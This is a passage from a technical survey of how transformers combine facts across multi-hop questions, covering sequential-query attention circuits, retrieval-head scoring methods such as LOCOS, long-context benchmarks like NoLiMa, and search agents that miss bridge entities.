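A score that high is good evidence that the model connects the two facts, although the order of the facts gives a small clue. Two chains can be ordered in six ways. In two of these, one chain finishes before the other begins, so a model could pair the facts correctly without matching the bridge entity. A model that used only this clue and otherwise guessed would be right 67% of the time, so a score a little above chance would not have been convincing.

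### The attention pattern before the transition

Here is an invented sequence with two chains, where each pair of names means that the first person is a parent of the second:

Ada Ben, Cleo Dan, Ben Eve, Dan Flo, Ada

The final "Ada" is the query, and the task is to name her grandchild. The answer is Eve, and Ben is the bridge entity.

During the guessing stage, each child's name reads all the parents' names before it in the second layer. In the third layer, the final "Ada" reads all four children's names equally. Each of them raises the score of its own name and lowers the scores of the parents it has read about:

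| Name that the final token reads | Score it raises | Scores it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ben | Ada |
| Dan | Dan | Ada, Cleo |
| Eve | Eve | Ada, Cleo, Ben |
| Flo | Flo | Ada, Cleo, Ben, Dan |

If every change counts as one point, Eve and Flo end with +1, Dan with 0, Ben with −1, Cleo with −3 and Ada with −4. The two highest scores belong to the two people who are children but not parents, so the model gives Eve and Flo about 50% each. It has no information about whose grandchildren they are.

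This is shortcut matching by answer type, learned from the layout of the sequence. Using the logit lens, Guo and colleagues found that at step 400 an end point's name raised its own score by 7.14 and lowered the scores of bridge entities earlier in the sequence by 1.55. The scores of bridge entities that came later barely changed (−0.02), so the penalty depends on what the model has read in that sequence, not on anything it has memorized about the names.

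The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the first layer at this stage. According to the main text, each child's name already attends only to its own parent, while the appendix describes attention spread evenly over all earlier names. Guessing could work under either description, because parents and children alternate and the model can distinguish them by position.

### The attention pattern after the transition

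The trained model uses what Guo and colleagues call a sequential query. It runs one lookup and uses the result for the next:

| Layer | Which token reads which | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each child reads its own parent | Ben's vector now includes "Ada", Dan's "Cleo", Eve's "Ben" and Flo's "Dan" |
| 2 | The final "Ada" reads Ben, whose vector includes "Ada" | The final token's vector now includes "Ben" |
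| 3 | The final token reads Eve, whose vector includes "Ben" | The model predicts Eve |

In the third layer, the QK circuit matches the "Ben" just copied to the final token with the "Ben" stored with Eve, and the OV circuit writes "Eve". The probability of the right answer rises from about 50% to nearly 100% in this example, and from 20% to nearly 100% with the five chains used in training. If the first two facts were changed to make Dan the child of Ada and Ben the child of Cleo, the same lookups would lead to Flo, but the guessing model would still give Eve and Flo about equal probability.

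Earlier theoretical work had proposed another method, the double induction head, which also uses the bridge entity but connects the chain before considering the query. In the second layer, "Eve" would attend to the first "Ben" and copy "Ada" from it. The final "Ada" could then match "Eve" directly in the third layer. This method needs fewer layers on long chains because its layer count grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops, while a sequential query needs one layer per hop plus one for the initial copying. For two hops, both methods take three layers, so it isn't very surprising that the model learned the sequential query, which is simpler.

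Guo and colleagues' evidence for the mechanism comes mainly from attention maps and the logit lens, as they did not patch activations in this model. Attention maps are more informative here than in a large model because skipping all the feed-forward layers made almost no difference to accuracy, which leaves the computation to three attention heads. The double induction head would also produce a visibly different map, with Eve attending to Ben in the second layer.

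Other small models learn this kind of procedure less reliably. In *Training a transformer to compose one step per layer*, a standard transformer did not consistently learn a sequential algorithm, even with a training schedule designed to encourage it. The problem is easier when the model writes out the steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to follow a path through a tree this way.

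### Why the change is sudden

To explain the jump, Guo and colleagues reduced the sequential query to three numbers. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly each child reads its parent, $\beta$ how strongly the query reads the bridge entity, and $\gamma$ how strongly it then reads the end point. They approximate attention with

$$S(u, M) = \frac{e^u}{e^u + M},$$

which is the weight on a token with score $u$ when $M$ other tokens have a score of zero. The strength of the three steps is then

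$$w_1 = S(\alpha, N), \qquad w_2 = S(\beta w_1, 2N), \qquad w_3 = S(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N),$$

where $N$ reflects the length of the sequence. The probability of the right answer is $S(30\,w_3, V)$, with $V$ the number of names in the vocabulary.

Each step depends on the ones before it. With $N = 23$, the length of the training sequences, and all three parameters at zero, $w_1$ is about 0.04 and $w_2$ about 0.02. Raising $\gamma$ to 5 leaves $w_3$ at about 0.02, because the product in the last step multiplies $\gamma$ by less than 0.001. If the first two steps already worked perfectly, the same change would raise $w_3$ to 0.76. Improving one step during training therefore helps little while the others are weak, but once they begin to form, each makes the others more useful.

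When the researchers trained this three-parameter model, its loss (a measure of its error) hardly moved for about 1,000 steps, then fell sharply as all three parameters rose together. Unlike the full transformer, the model had no early period of learning to guess, which was expected because its equations contain no way to guess.

Guo and colleagues take this to confirm that the guessing mechanism causes the slow early improvement and the sequential query causes the jump. The second claim has better support, since the simulation shows that a sequential query alone can produce a sudden drop. However, they built that mechanism into the equations, so the simulation cannot show that nothing else contributed in the transformer. Disabling each mechanism in the transformer during training would test the claims directly. The step counts are also not comparable, because the two models were trained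 differently.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

LLaMA-2-7B's guesses resembled those of the small transformer before the jump. Guo and colleagues therefore predicted that a little training would teach LLaMA-2-7B a sequential query, and that the skill would carry over to prompts with more distracting chains. A model that had only learned to choose between two end points would probably fail when given five.

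They fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts, each with one true chain and one distracting chain, and tested it on prompts with up to five chains in total. The original model did badly with any distracting chain, giving the right end point about the same probability as each wrong one. The fine-tuned model still gave the right answer a high probability with five chains, although it had never trained on more than two.

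This is good evidence that the model had stopped guessing and was connecting facts, but weaker evidence that it used the sequential query. A double induction head would also handle extra chains, because each end point would still connect only to its own start. Guo and colleagues did not report examining the fine-tuned model's internals to see which mechanism it used.

Changing the order of the facts could help to distinguish a double induction head from a sequential query. A transformer reads from left to right, so "Eve" can pick up "Ada" from the first "Ben" only if the fact about Ada and Ben comes first. If the fact about Ben and Eve came first, a double induction head of this kind would fail, but the sequential query should still work because the final token can read everything before it. Guo and colleagues never used that order, but *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive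 Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses it to train a five-layer transformer on a similar task.

The fine-tuning test also varied the number of chains but apparently not the kind of text. Its prompts repeat each name exactly and state every fact in a fixed form. HotpotQA passages are ordinary prose, and a second passage may use a different form of the bridge entity's name.

### When the facts are in the model's memory

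A two-step lookup carries over less well when the model has to recall the facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 symbolic facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data included every fact by itself, plus 273,600 two-hop questions that used only 95% of the facts, so the other 5% never appeared in a chain.

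The August 2026 study then tested new combinations. The last column gives results for a changed design, explained below:

| First fact used in training chains? | Second fact used in training chains? | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | About 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | Over 80% | 97% |
| Yes | No | Almost 0% | 97% |
| No | No | Almost 0% | 84% |

(An appendix gives lower scores for a looped model, 80% in the second row and 60% in the last.)

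Like Guo and colleagues' model, this one learned a shortcut first. Early in training, the researchers could read the final answer from the model's activity before the bridge entity had clearly formed, so the model was probably memorizing each two-hop answer separately. Later, the bridge entity became readable and the model began to answer new questions. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar progression from memorization to new combinations of familiar facts, and then to combinations that include less familiar facts.

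To see what had changed, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the model represented an entity in the same way whichever fact led to it. Suppose Ben is both Ada's child and Gus's employer. They would insert the model's vector for Gus's employer into a question about Ada's child. If the model still answers correctly, the two vectors for Ben are interchangeable. Early in training, this swap usually failed. It began to work for facts used in chains at about the time the model could answer new combinations of them. It began to work for the other facts later, as scores in the second row of the table improved.

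Unstable representations of the bridge entity can therefore explain why the model was slow to use unfamiliar first facts. They don't explain why it still failed with unfamiliar second facts after 3.5 million training steps. In those cases, the lower layers produced the bridge entity correctly, and the problem was in the layers above.

When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they learned to do only for facts that appeared second in training chains. Attention-blocking experiments support this explanation. Blocking the last three layers from reading the entity in a single-fact question hardly changed accuracy, but blocking them from reading the bridge entity in a two-hop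 question reduced it almost to zero.

Biran and colleagues had suspected something similar in pretrained models. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* also supports this account. It compares models of different sizes and finds that a transformer seemingly must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but not when it writes out the steps.

In the looped model, the upper four layers use the same parameters as the lower four, so a fact learned in the lower layers is also available for the second hop. This also forces the model to represent a bridge entity much as it represents the same entity in the input. The cosine similarity between the two representations, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, rose from about 0 to 0.81. On ordinary-language questions built from Wikidata, looped models scored 62–66% when neither fact had appeared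 in a training chain. More passes can support longer chains. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports a model that solved chains of up to 25 hops with ten passes.

The small transformer of Guo and colleagues avoids this problem because its facts are in the prompt, where every layer can read them. Its training also ensured that it could handle new facts, since each sequence reassigned the names. A model may therefore be able to combine two facts when the passages are supplied but not when it has to recall them from memory.

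### From a small model to a pretrained one

The three-layer transformer shows that ordinary training can produce evidence finding. Training neither labeled the bridge entity nor rewarded the model for finding it, but the model learned to use it because nothing else gave the right answer reliably. Before that, the model relied for hundreds of steps on a shortcut that was partly successful. On a dataset like HotpotQA, where the answer type is often enough to find the answer, training would push a model much less strongly to replace a shortcut with evidence finding.

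The result does not show that a pretrained model uses the same three lookups. A large model has hundreds of attention heads, with feed-forward layers between them, and it learned from text in which names, topics and stored facts often point to the same answer. It also may not switch cleanly from one method to another. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) found that, within the same pretrained models, some heads favor the correct continuation while others favor an error, and that removing some of the second group could restore the right answer. For facts recalled from memory, *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) describes it as an open question whether models solve two-step tasks by combining the steps at all.

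The small model is most useful for making specific predictions about larger models. If fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B uses a sequential query, the final token should contain information about the bridge entity somewhere in the middle layers. Replacing that information with the bridge entity from the distracting chain should make the model answer with that chain's end point, even though the prompt is unchanged. If the model uses a double induction head instead, the same replacement should have little effect, because the end point would already have been connected to the name in the query.

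## Literal matching and retrieval by meaning in attention heads

Guo and colleagues could work out what each attention head did in their small transformer because it had only three. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024. To find its retrieval heads, which bring information from the supplied text into the answer, researchers score every head and then disable the highest-scoring ones. Most of these scores depend only on where a head attends, but a newer one also measures the head's output.

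### Heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced the first such score. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short statement containing the answer (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text (the haystack). A head copies a token if two conditions hold when the model generates it. The head must give its highest attention weight to a token in the needle, and that token must be the one the model generates. The score is the share of the answer that the head copies:

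$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap a|}{|a|}$$

Here $a$ is the set of tokens in the answer and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies. Suppose the answer is "Chief of Protocol", with one token per word. A head would score 2/3 if it attends most to "Chief" and "Protocol" as the model generates each of those words, but misses "of".

Every long-context model that Wu and colleagues examined had retrieval heads, and they made up less than 5% of all heads.

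The score detects only copying. A head that attends to "Paris" and makes "France" more likely scores zero, however much it helps, because the two words differ. The score also ignores the OV circuit, so a head that attends to "Protocol" at the right moment gets a full score even if its output has no effect on the answer.

The heads that retrieve information also vary from token to token, which a fixed list doesn't show. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that about 13 heads in Llama 3.1 8B copied at a typical token, but 238 heads did so at least once. Disabling the heads that were copying at each token reduced accuracy far more than disabling a similar number from a fixed list. The comparison slightly favors the changing set, because the researchers let the model generate each token first and then disabled the heads that had copied it.

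HotpotQA answers may require more than copying, so Lin and colleagues used a looser score for that dataset, the share of a head's attention that goes to the supporting facts. The score leaves out the first tokens of the prompt and the most recent ones, which tend to attract attention regardless of content. The highest-scoring heads again changed from token to token, and disabling them lowered F1 more than disabling a fixed set. A list based on average scores could therefore miss a head that matters for only one step of a chain.

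### Scoring heads by the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement that a head copy anything. They measured how much attention the question's tokens give to the gold passages:

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\;\sum_{j \in D^*} A_{tj}$$

An attention head's score is the share of attention that each question token gives to the gold passages, averaged over all the question tokens. If a question has four tokens that give 50%, 10%, 20% and 40% of their attention to the gold passages, the score is 0.30. The calculation doesn't use the answer, so the method needs only questions with marked gold passages. The paper used 70 questions from LongMemEval, which tests memory over long chats, instead of artificial needles.

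In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the 32 heads with the highest scores made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Disabling the top 32 by the original score did much less damage, and only eight heads were on both lists. This is surprising because the original score was designed around that test. One possible reason is that many heads can copy a word once the model has found the right place, so losing a few matters less.

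The query-focused heads are also useful for choosing passages. On two multi-hop tests, Llama 3.1 8B did more than 10% better when given only the passages these heads favored than when given the full text. To rank the passages, Zhang, Yin and colleagues took each passage's score and subtracted the score it received when the question was "N/A", since some passages attract attention whatever the question is.

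A high score does not show how a head found the gold passages. On the Corliss Archer question, a head that matches words would attend strongly to the film passage. Because the formula sums attention over all the gold passages, this head could score well without attending to the passage on Temple. Scoring the two passages separately would distinguish it from a head that attends to both.

### Questions that share no words with the evidence

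In many needle tests, the question and the needle share words, which makes the needle easy to find. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) avoid this overlap in *NOLIMA*, short for "no literal matching". For example, the needle might say that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, while the question asks which character has been to Paris. The model has to connect the tower with the city, because matching words will not lead it to the sentence. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives a similar example with the Semper Opera House and Dresden.

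Modarressi and colleagues first gave the test to 12 models that could all accept at least 128,000 tokens. The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts* describes the models as failing when they could not rely on matching words. The score of GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

Small models still do badly when the test excludes shared words. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on such a test fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. Scores fell much less over the same range on an ordinary question-answering test that allows shared words, from 86.4% to 77.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 85.2% to 75.4% for Qwen3-4B.

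*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* by Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) reports a similar contrast in newer models. One of its tests hides two facts among thousands of others. In one example, the two facts are that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand and that Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai. The question asks which smart wearable was launched by a company based in Mumbai. Answering it requires both facts, but the question repeats most of their words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% on this test with texts of up to 700,000 characters.

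On their version of NoLiMa, the same model scored only 56% at 700,000 characters, even on the easier questions. So it did worse at finding one sentence that shares no words with the question than at finding and combining two sentences that do. The surrounding text may explain part of the gap, because the first test uses lists of unrelated facts and NoLiMa uses passages from books.

Banerjee and colleagues asked two kinds of question about each needle. If the needle says that Stuart has been vegan for years, the easier question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals. The harder one asks who cannot eat Brandade, so the model also has to know that Brandade is a fish dish. These are the scores when the models gave only an answer:

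| Model | Easier, 10,000 characters | Easier, 1 million | Harder, 10,000 characters | Harder, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 88% | 100% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 50% | 63% | 25% |

Each score comes from only 16 cases, so one answer changes it by about 6 points. That may be why Gemini 3 Flash scored higher on the harder questions when given a hundred times as much text. The cases cover only two subjects, veganism and lactose intolerance. By comparison, *HeadMem* (2026), which turns retrieval heads into a compact memory, uses 58 combinations of needle and question from NoLiMa. Still, a model from 2025 could find a sentence by its meaning in a million characters, at least on these subjects.

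### What a head writes toward the answer

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) report in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that, under the original retrieval score, the top-scoring head averages 0.97 on the ordinary needle test but only 0.03 on NoLiMa. They attribute the drop to how the score is defined, since models can still answer some NoLiMa questions.

Their explanation, that the answer may share no words with the needle, is not quite right for NoLiMa, whose needles contain the character's name. A head could copy "Yuki" directly, but the low score suggests that heads rarely give the name their highest attention weight when the model generates it.

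Instead, a head might read "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki". This need not involve much interpretation of the sentence, because the name comes first and an earlier layer can copy it into the vector at "Eiffel Tower", just as each child's vector came to include the parent's name in Guo and colleagues' transformer. Some NoLiMa needles put the name last, as in "There was a vegan guest, named Stuart", so the vector at "vegan" cannot contain the name, which has not appeared yet. Scoring the two kinds of needle separately would show how often heads rely on a name that an earlier layer has copied.

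Logit-Contribution Scoring, or LOCOS, measures what a head writes as well as where it reads. A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. The head's contribution to the answer's logit from position $j$ is

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_y^{T}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

As before, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $W_O W_V x_j$ is the output of the OV circuit. The vector $u_y$ is the direction that raises the logit of the answer $y$. If the OV output is orthogonal to $u_y$, the contribution is zero however strong the attention is.

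Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two heads that read "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". Dividing each contribution by its attention weight gives the middle column:

| | Attention weight | Written toward "Yuki" per unit of attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Head B | 0.08 | About 16 | 1.3 |

A score based on attention would choose head A, while LOCOS chooses head B. (The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a particular run.)

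A head could also raise the logit of "Yuki" wherever it reads, perhaps because it favors names in general. LOCOS therefore compares the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has $n$ of the $N$ tokens, the two contributions are

$$\Phi^+ = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j, \qquad \Phi^- = \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j.$$

The factor in front of the second sum scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. The head's final score is the average of $\Phi^+ - \Phi^-$ over all correctly generated answer tokens, using only trials where the model gets more than half of the answer's words right.

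In the paper's worked example, also illustrative, a 12-token needle sits in 3,000 tokens of text. The needle contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. Scaling the second figure to the needle's length gives $58.3 \times 12/2988 \approx 0.23$, so the difference is about 4.5.

This head gets a high score even though more than 90% of its contribution comes from outside the needle. That is reasonable if the other tokens raise the logits of all names about equally, because this would not favor Yuki. But LOCOS measures only the effect on the correct answer, so it can't be used to confirm this. Comparing Yuki's logit with another character's would also be useful.

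### Disabling the highest-scoring heads

Gema and colleagues scored the heads of six models: Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion) and OLMo 3.1 (32 billion). They used NoLiMa's easier questions and texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They then disabled up to 50 heads at a time and tested the models on 800 other trials.

A head was disabled by replacing its query with its average query from 50 trials. Its attention then no longer depends on the text at the current token and spreads out roughly evenly. The head's OV circuit still works, but the head no longer reads from the positions that matter for the question.

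These results are for Qwen3-8B with 50 of its 1,152 heads disabled. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a model's answer shares with the correct one. A perfect match scores 1.

| How the researchers chose the heads | NoLiMa score |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Original score, measured on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Original score, measured on the ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
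| Attention alone, comparing the needle with the rest of the text | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, regardless of how many were disabled. Disabling only the top five heads by LOCOS lowered the score to 0.321, while disabling the top five by the original score did no harm. In four of the other five models, disabling the top 50 heads by LOCOS also brought the score close to zero. In the fifth, Qwen3-32B, the score was 0.077.

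These drops could be almost automatic, because LOCOS chooses heads that raise the answer's logit, and disabling them might lower that logit even if they had nothing to do with retrieval. Gema and colleagues therefore disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which also contribute to the answer's logit but mostly from outside the needle. Performance stayed near its original level.

That control is helpful but may be weaker than it looks. A head that already spreads its attention over the whole text changes little when the method makes its attention nearly uniform. The method may therefore disable the negative-scoring heads less thoroughly than the heads that concentrate on the needle.

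A separate control tested whether the ablation simply broke the models. With their top heads disabled, the models could still match cities to countries, answer popular trivia questions from memory and do simple arithmetic about as well as before. So these heads matter much more for using supplied text than for producing an answer in general.

Disabling these heads also lowered scores on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa, so the heads are not specific to retrieval by meaning. Some of them probably copy words when the answer can be copied.

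The effect extended to multi-hop questions. With the same 50 heads disabled, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. MuSiQue excludes many questions that a model could answer by skipping a step. A typical BABILong question asks where a football is after Daniel has picked it up and walked to the kitchen, with unrelated events in between. Across both tests and all six models, disabling random heads changed accuracy by more than 0.05 in only one of twelve cases.

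### Where attention-based scores do as well or better

LOCOS differs from the original score by including the OV circuit and comparing the needle with the rest of the text. The attention-only score in the table keeps the comparison but leaves out the OV circuit. On Qwen3-8B, performance drops from 0.292 with the original score to 0.148 with the attention-only score and 0.000 with LOCOS, so the comparison accounts for about half of LOCOS's improvement over the original score.

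How much the OV circuit helps depends on the model. In Qwen3-32B, disabling 50 heads chosen by LOCOS lowered the NoLiMa score to 0.077, compared with 0.346 for heads chosen by attention alone. LOCOS was also better on Gemma 3 12B, and the two methods did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo 3.1. Attention alone was better on Gemma 3 27B, where disabling 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

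Gema and colleagues tested whether the reversal comes from LOCOS's assumption that a head's output goes straight to the final logits. Later layers can amplify or cancel that output, and feed-forward layers can turn it into something else. To account for this, they tried a tuned lens, a learned correction for each layer that predicts how a vector there will affect the model's output. On Gemma 3 27B, this closed much of the gap when they disabled 50 heads but made the method worse when they disabled only a few, so the assumption explains only part of the reversal.

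On MuSiQue, a multi-hop benchmark, disabling the top heads by the original copying score hurt performance more than disabling those chosen by LOCOS in three of the six models (both Gemma models and OLMo 3.1). Gema and colleagues suggest that multi-hop questions need copying as well as retrieval by meaning. This is plausible because MuSiQue's answers come from the passages, so the model can often copy them once it has found the right place.

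On BABILong, by contrast, disabling the copying heads slightly raised accuracy in three models, while disabling the heads chosen by LOCOS lowered it in all six. Across the two tests, disabling the LOCOS heads lowered accuracy the most in six of the twelve cases. The advantage of LOCOS is therefore clearest on NoLiMa, the kind of test used to choose its heads.

Gema and colleagues did not include the query-focused score in their comparison. This is a significant omission because query-focused heads also had a much larger effect than the original heads and do not depend on copying. The attention-only score is similar, but it measures attention while the model generates the answer, whereas the query-focused score measures attention from the question.

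### Do attention weights explain behaviour?

The two heads that read "Eiffel Tower" illustrate an older problem with using attention weights to explain predictions. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that these weights are a poor guide to why a model makes its predictions, partly because very different weights could often lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. In 2020, Bastings and Filippova recommended methods based on gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each input word would affect the output.

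LOCOS handles one objection to attention weights well, because it can distinguish two heads that have identical attention but different OV circuits. No score based only on attention can do this. Gema and colleagues also prove that LOCOS reduces to a comparison of attention weights when a head writes the same amount toward the answer from every position. In that case attention is a fair guide to the head's contribution, but a head that retrieves by meaning will usually write different amounts from different positions.

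The ablations give evidence that the chosen heads affect the output, which attention weights alone could not. But they test heads in groups, so Gema and colleagues used activation patching to check individual heads. They ran a model with the needle removed or scrambled, restored one head's activity from a normal run, and measured how far the correct answer recovered relative to its strongest competitor.

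Of the ten heads that mattered most in this test, only two were among LOCOS's top ten for Qwen3-8B, and only three for Gemma 3 12B. Most heads in both lists were in late layers. The lists may differ partly because patching a single head misses cases where other heads can do the same job, while LOCOS misses contributions that pass through feed-forward layers. A high LOCOS score is therefore weak evidence that a particular head is important by itself.

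In Gemma 3 27B, attention weights alone identified more influential heads than LOCOS did. Attention weights are incomplete as an explanation, but they contain useful information that LOCOS can miss.

### Retrieval by meaning and the second lookup

A model can find Yuki without matching words and without evidence finding. The text contains only one relevant fact, and the model already associates the Eiffel Tower with Paris. Training may have given the two names related vectors, so an attention head could match "Paris" in the question directly to "Eiffel Tower" in the needle. This is a single lookup, although it relies on meaning. A similar association could lead a model from "Corliss Archer" to Temple's passage without reading the film passage.

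Banerjee and colleagues came closer to writing questions that require two facts from the text. They added a second sentence that contradicts common knowledge. For example, if the text says that Stuart is vegan and the added sentence says that falafel contains minced lamb, the answer to who cannot eat falafel depends on the false claim. GLM-5.2 answered 72% of such questions correctly, compared with 79% when the added facts were true. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did well with false facts, but GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 28% with true facts to 8% with false ones.

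Knowing about real falafel would not lead a model to choose Stuart. But he is the only character whose diet the inserted sentences describe, so a model could choose him without using the claim about lamb. Adding a second character with a different dietary restriction, such as a nut allergy, would make that shortcut less reliable.

LOCOS has a related limitation on multi-hop questions because it measures only contributions to the final answer. In Guo and colleagues' transformer, it would favor the third-layer head, which writes the answer "Eve", and could give a very low score to the second-layer head, which finds "Ben", even though the chain fails without that head. For the Corliss Archer question, it could also miss a head that reads the film passage and writes information about Temple.

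The large drop on MuSiQue does not remove this doubt, because disabling the heads that read the final answer would lower accuracy whether the model had found the right passage through the bridge entity or through a shortcut. One could check for the first lookup by replacing $u_y$ in the formula with the direction for "Temple" and measuring how much each head writes in that direction before the model begins to answer.

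## Attention heads that identify an entity the question does not name

To answer the Corliss Archer question from its passages, a model has to work out that "the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer" is Shirley Temple. Many search systems skip that step and instead compare the whole question with each passage. In 2026, several groups looked for attention heads that connect such a description to the entity it describes, and some used those heads to guide a search.

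### The passage that a search overlooks

In HotpotQA, Kumar's similarity scores favoured passages like the one on *Kiss and Tell* over those with the answer. The scores came from an embedding model, which turns each text into a single vector. In 2WikiMultihopQA, the gap depended on the type of question. It was wider than in HotpotQA for compositional and inference questions but almost absent for comparison questions. The table shows how often a gold passage was more similar to the question than a distractor was:

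| Question type | Gold passages without the answer | Gold passages with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 98% | 97% |
| Compositional | 98% | 71% |
| Inference | 97% | 68% |

Comparison questions name both of their subjects, but the other two types leave out the bridge entity, as in the question about Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather. On MuSiQue, the figure for all gold passages fell from 82% for two-step questions to 68% for four-step ones.

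Some systems check each passage separately and discard any that don't seem to support an answer. On HotpotQA, this filtering lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's exact-match score from 47.0 to 33.6, because it kept only 46% of the gold passages. No single passage supports the answer to a two-step question, so the filter should not have required each passage to do so on its own.

When Kumar checked passages against a sub-question, the checking model's score for recognising the passage needed at a later step rose from 0.546 to 0.840, where 0.5 is chance. But Kumar had filled in the answers to the earlier steps. For the Corliss Archer question, the sub-question would ask what government position Shirley Temple held, so the model could find the second passage by matching her name. When Qwen2.5-7B had to write the sub-question itself from the original question and the top-ranked passage, the score was only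 0.637.

Search agents, which are language models that write their own queries, have a similar problem. *DetouR* (Chen, Shi et al., 2026) gives the example of a question about the burial place of Nancy Lincoln's husband. The agent's first search returned her page, which links to Thomas Lincoln's, but the agent then searched for Joseph Hanks.

Across four agents, 53–73% of the HotpotQA gold pages that an agent never retrieved were linked from one of that agent's top three results. This is partly because Yang and colleagues chose most of HotpotQA's article pairs by following a link from one article to the other. Over a fifth of the agents' follow-up searches nearly repeated an earlier query, and these near-repeats found about one new gold page per hundred searches.

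### Searches that lose track of a step

When an agent answers wrongly without having retrieved a gold passage, the search program may have been unable to find the passage, or the agent may never have sent the right query. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*. One of their questions asks who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. An agent might settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and spend its remaining searches on Nell's marriage, even though the passages on the real publisher, Frederick Douglass, and his wife were available.

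In one experiment, an agent received a checklist of the sub-questions it still had to answer, while the search program and the collection of texts stayed the same. Any gold passage the agent found only with the checklist must therefore have been retrievable without it. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, the number of wrong answers with a missing gold passage fell from 382 to 234 with one embedding model and from 383 to 274 with another.

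These drops probably overstate how much evidence the checklist recovered. If the agent ticked off a sub-question before finding its gold passage, the researchers counted the mistake as a reasoning error. The same mistake by an agent without a checklist would count as missing evidence. With the first embedding model, reasoning errors rose from about 50 to about 139 while the total number of wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533, so some failures may only have changed category. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the labelling problem. They also caution that the drop does not equal the number of searches that had lost track, because the two agents failed on different questions.

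The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but newer models also stop too early. *AgentHop* (2026) tests 19 models on searches through networks of scientific citations. On questions that required more than one paper, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 answered too early in 34–44% of their failures. Others, including Gemini 3 Flash, often kept reading after they had found all the information the question required.

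### Finding the heads

An agent that writes out each step can name the bridge entity in its next query, but writing the steps takes time. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Route*, asked whether a model identifies the entity while it is still reading. They gave Qwen3-4B a set of passages followed by a question and measured the output of each attention head at each word of the question.

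Suppose the mentions of an entity $e$ are at positions $M_e$ in the passages. The head's score at question word $t$ is

$$s_h(t,e) = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{j \in M_e} A_{tj}\, W_O W_V\, x_j \right\rVert}{\left\lVert \sum_{j} A_{tj}\, W_O W_V\, x_j \right\rVert}$$

The numerator is the size of the part of the head's output that comes from the mentions of $e$, and the denominator is the size of its whole output at that word. If the mentions of Temple contribute a vector of length 0.6 at the word "portrayed" and the head's whole output there has length 1, the score is 0.6. Contributions in opposite directions can cancel, so the score isn't strictly a share. Like LOCOS, it includes the OV circuit, but it doesn't require a head to affect the final answer directly, so it can detect a head that only helps with the first lookup.

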